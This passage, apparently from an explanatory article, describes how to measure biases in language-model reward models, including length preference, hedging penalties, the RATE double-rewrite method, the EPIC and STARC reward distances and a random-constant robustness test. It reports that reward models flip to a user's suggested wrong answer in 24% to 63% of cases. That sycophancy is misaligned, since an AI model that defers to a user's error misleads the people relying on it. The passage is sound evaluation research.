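The older DeBERTa model performed at about chance when the solutions were similar in length and strongly favored the longer one when they weren't. The four newer models favored the shorter one, which the researchers attribute to efforts to remove the preference for long answers. However, a language model wrote the longer solutions, and any mistakes it introduced would also lower the newer models' scores.

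For hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 23 points on average. A sensible reward model might penalize hedging when it can identify the right answer, and not otherwise. The AllenAI model did this on one set of factual questions. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 24% of the time when it had not. On mathematics, both figures were almost 100%, so its penalty for hedging did not depend on whether it could identify the right answer.

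The test for sycophancy added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. The models chose among answers to the same prompt, so offsets cannot explain the switches. Some switches may be ordinary instability, because almost any change to a prompt could flip a close decision. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead would show how many.

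The evidence on writing style is weaker. The researchers measured how typical a response was of one language model's writing, compared with other models, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers used ranks, which do not depend on the reward's unit, but they pooled 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts. Adding a different offset to each prompt's rewards would change the pooled ranking and therefore the correlations. Comparing the two responses to each prompt would avoid this problem.

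The same paper reports that an earlier method for correcting length bias reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The method removed a pattern across prompts but did not help the model choose between responses to the same prompt.

### Edits that change more than one thing

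The score gap between two matched responses isolates the effect of one attribute only if the responses differ in nothing else. Making a response longer may also make it clearer, and a language model asked to change a response's tone may also correct its spelling. The gap then includes the effect of the unintended change.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting each response twice, first to change the feature of interest and then to change it back. It then compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. If the rewriting model corrects spelling every time, both texts have correct spelling and the effect of the correction cancels.

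The researchers tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with one. In one example, the original scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to remove the initial vowel but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, comparing two rewrites kept giving an effect near zero as the researchers added more mistakes, but comparing the original with a single rewrite did not.

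The method assumes that the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature being studied. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since lengthening a text can introduce errors that shortening it does not. A researcher can check for such problems by reading a sample of the pairs and comparing their lengths.

Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on the scores of real reward models than a comparison of average scores for long and short responses suggested. In that comparison, the long responses also differ from the short ones in other ways, and they may answer different prompts with different offsets. The double rewrite always compares responses to the same prompt.

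### Distances between reward functions

The designs so far test particular features. A researcher may instead want a single number for how much two reward models differ overall. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced such a measure, called EPIC, for general decision problems. It first replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

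C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, and E averages over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. Potential shaping lowers the reward of every step out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average of R(s, A, S′) from R(s, a, s′) cancels that amount. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive factor doesn't change the correlation, so rewards that differ only by potential shaping and such a factor have a distance of 0. Exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

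For complete responses, shaping adds the same constant to every score for a given prompt, so a simple adaptation is to subtract each prompt's mean score and correlate the remainders. Suppose one model scores three soup answers 5, 3 and 1 and three tenancy answers −2.0, −2.1 and −2.2. Another scores the soup answers 0, 1 and −4 and the tenancy answers 6, 5 and 4. The raw correlation is −0.66, which would suggest that the models have opposite preferences. After centring, it is 0.72, which gives a distance of 0.37. The models mostly agree about which answers to each prompt are better, but the raw correlation hides this because their offsets differ between prompts.

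*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances with stronger guarantees than EPIC. Each removes potential shaping and differences that average out over random outcomes, rescales both rewards to a standard size, and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance limits how much a policy can lose under one reward when a developer improves it under the other, and a large distance guarantees that a substantial loss is possible. EPIC gives a weaker upper limit on this loss and no lower limit.

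In small simulated problems with 32 states, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a larger simulation of a robot arm, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was 0, got an estimate of 0.90, probably because the calculation turned all the noise into positive distance. Two opposite rewards got 1.71. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but the 0.90 was misleading as an absolute value.

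These distances are harder to use with language models. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. For text, EPIC's random sampling would include transitions from one half-written answer to an unrelated one, which adding a token can never produce. STARC accounts for which steps are possible, but its theorems assume a finite number of states, and sampling can cover only a tiny share of all possible texts. Ordinary reward models also score unfinished responses unreliably. The centred correlation avoids unfinished responses, but it describes only the responses in the sample and guarantees nothing about trained policies.

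Two reward models can also be close because they share a mistake. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances particularly for datasets that contain the true reward, which is rarely available for open-ended conversation.

### The random-constant test

Skalse and colleagues, in their study of what data can reveal about a reward, give a general criterion: the data are sufficient for a conclusion if every reward that fits them equally well leads to the same conclusion. This suggests a simple test for any claim based on scores:

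1. Draw a random constant for each prompt and add it to all the scores for that prompt. Treat two wordings of a prompt as two prompts.
2. Multiply all of a reward model's scores by a random positive number, using a separate number for each model.
3. Repeat the analysis, and do this many times with new random numbers.

If the constants in the group-bias example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the raw difference of −5 becomes positive in about 24% of runs. The matched pairs give the same number of wins in every run, and their interval always includes zero.

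A claim that fails the test may still be true, but it needs more evidence. If the constants changed the conclusion, it needs labels that apply to all prompts. If only the multiplication did, a calibration check may be enough. A claim can also pass the test when the responses being compared are badly matched, for example when every edit also corrects the spelling.

A published comparison should state:

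- the exact reward model and version, and whether it learned from preference pairs or ratings
- the number and source of the prompts, and whether each comparison stays within one prompt
- the exact edit, with examples, and how it changed length and fluency
- the mean gap, the share of wins and ties, and a typical gap for the same model
- an interval calculated over prompts
- whether the conclusion survives random constants and a change of scale
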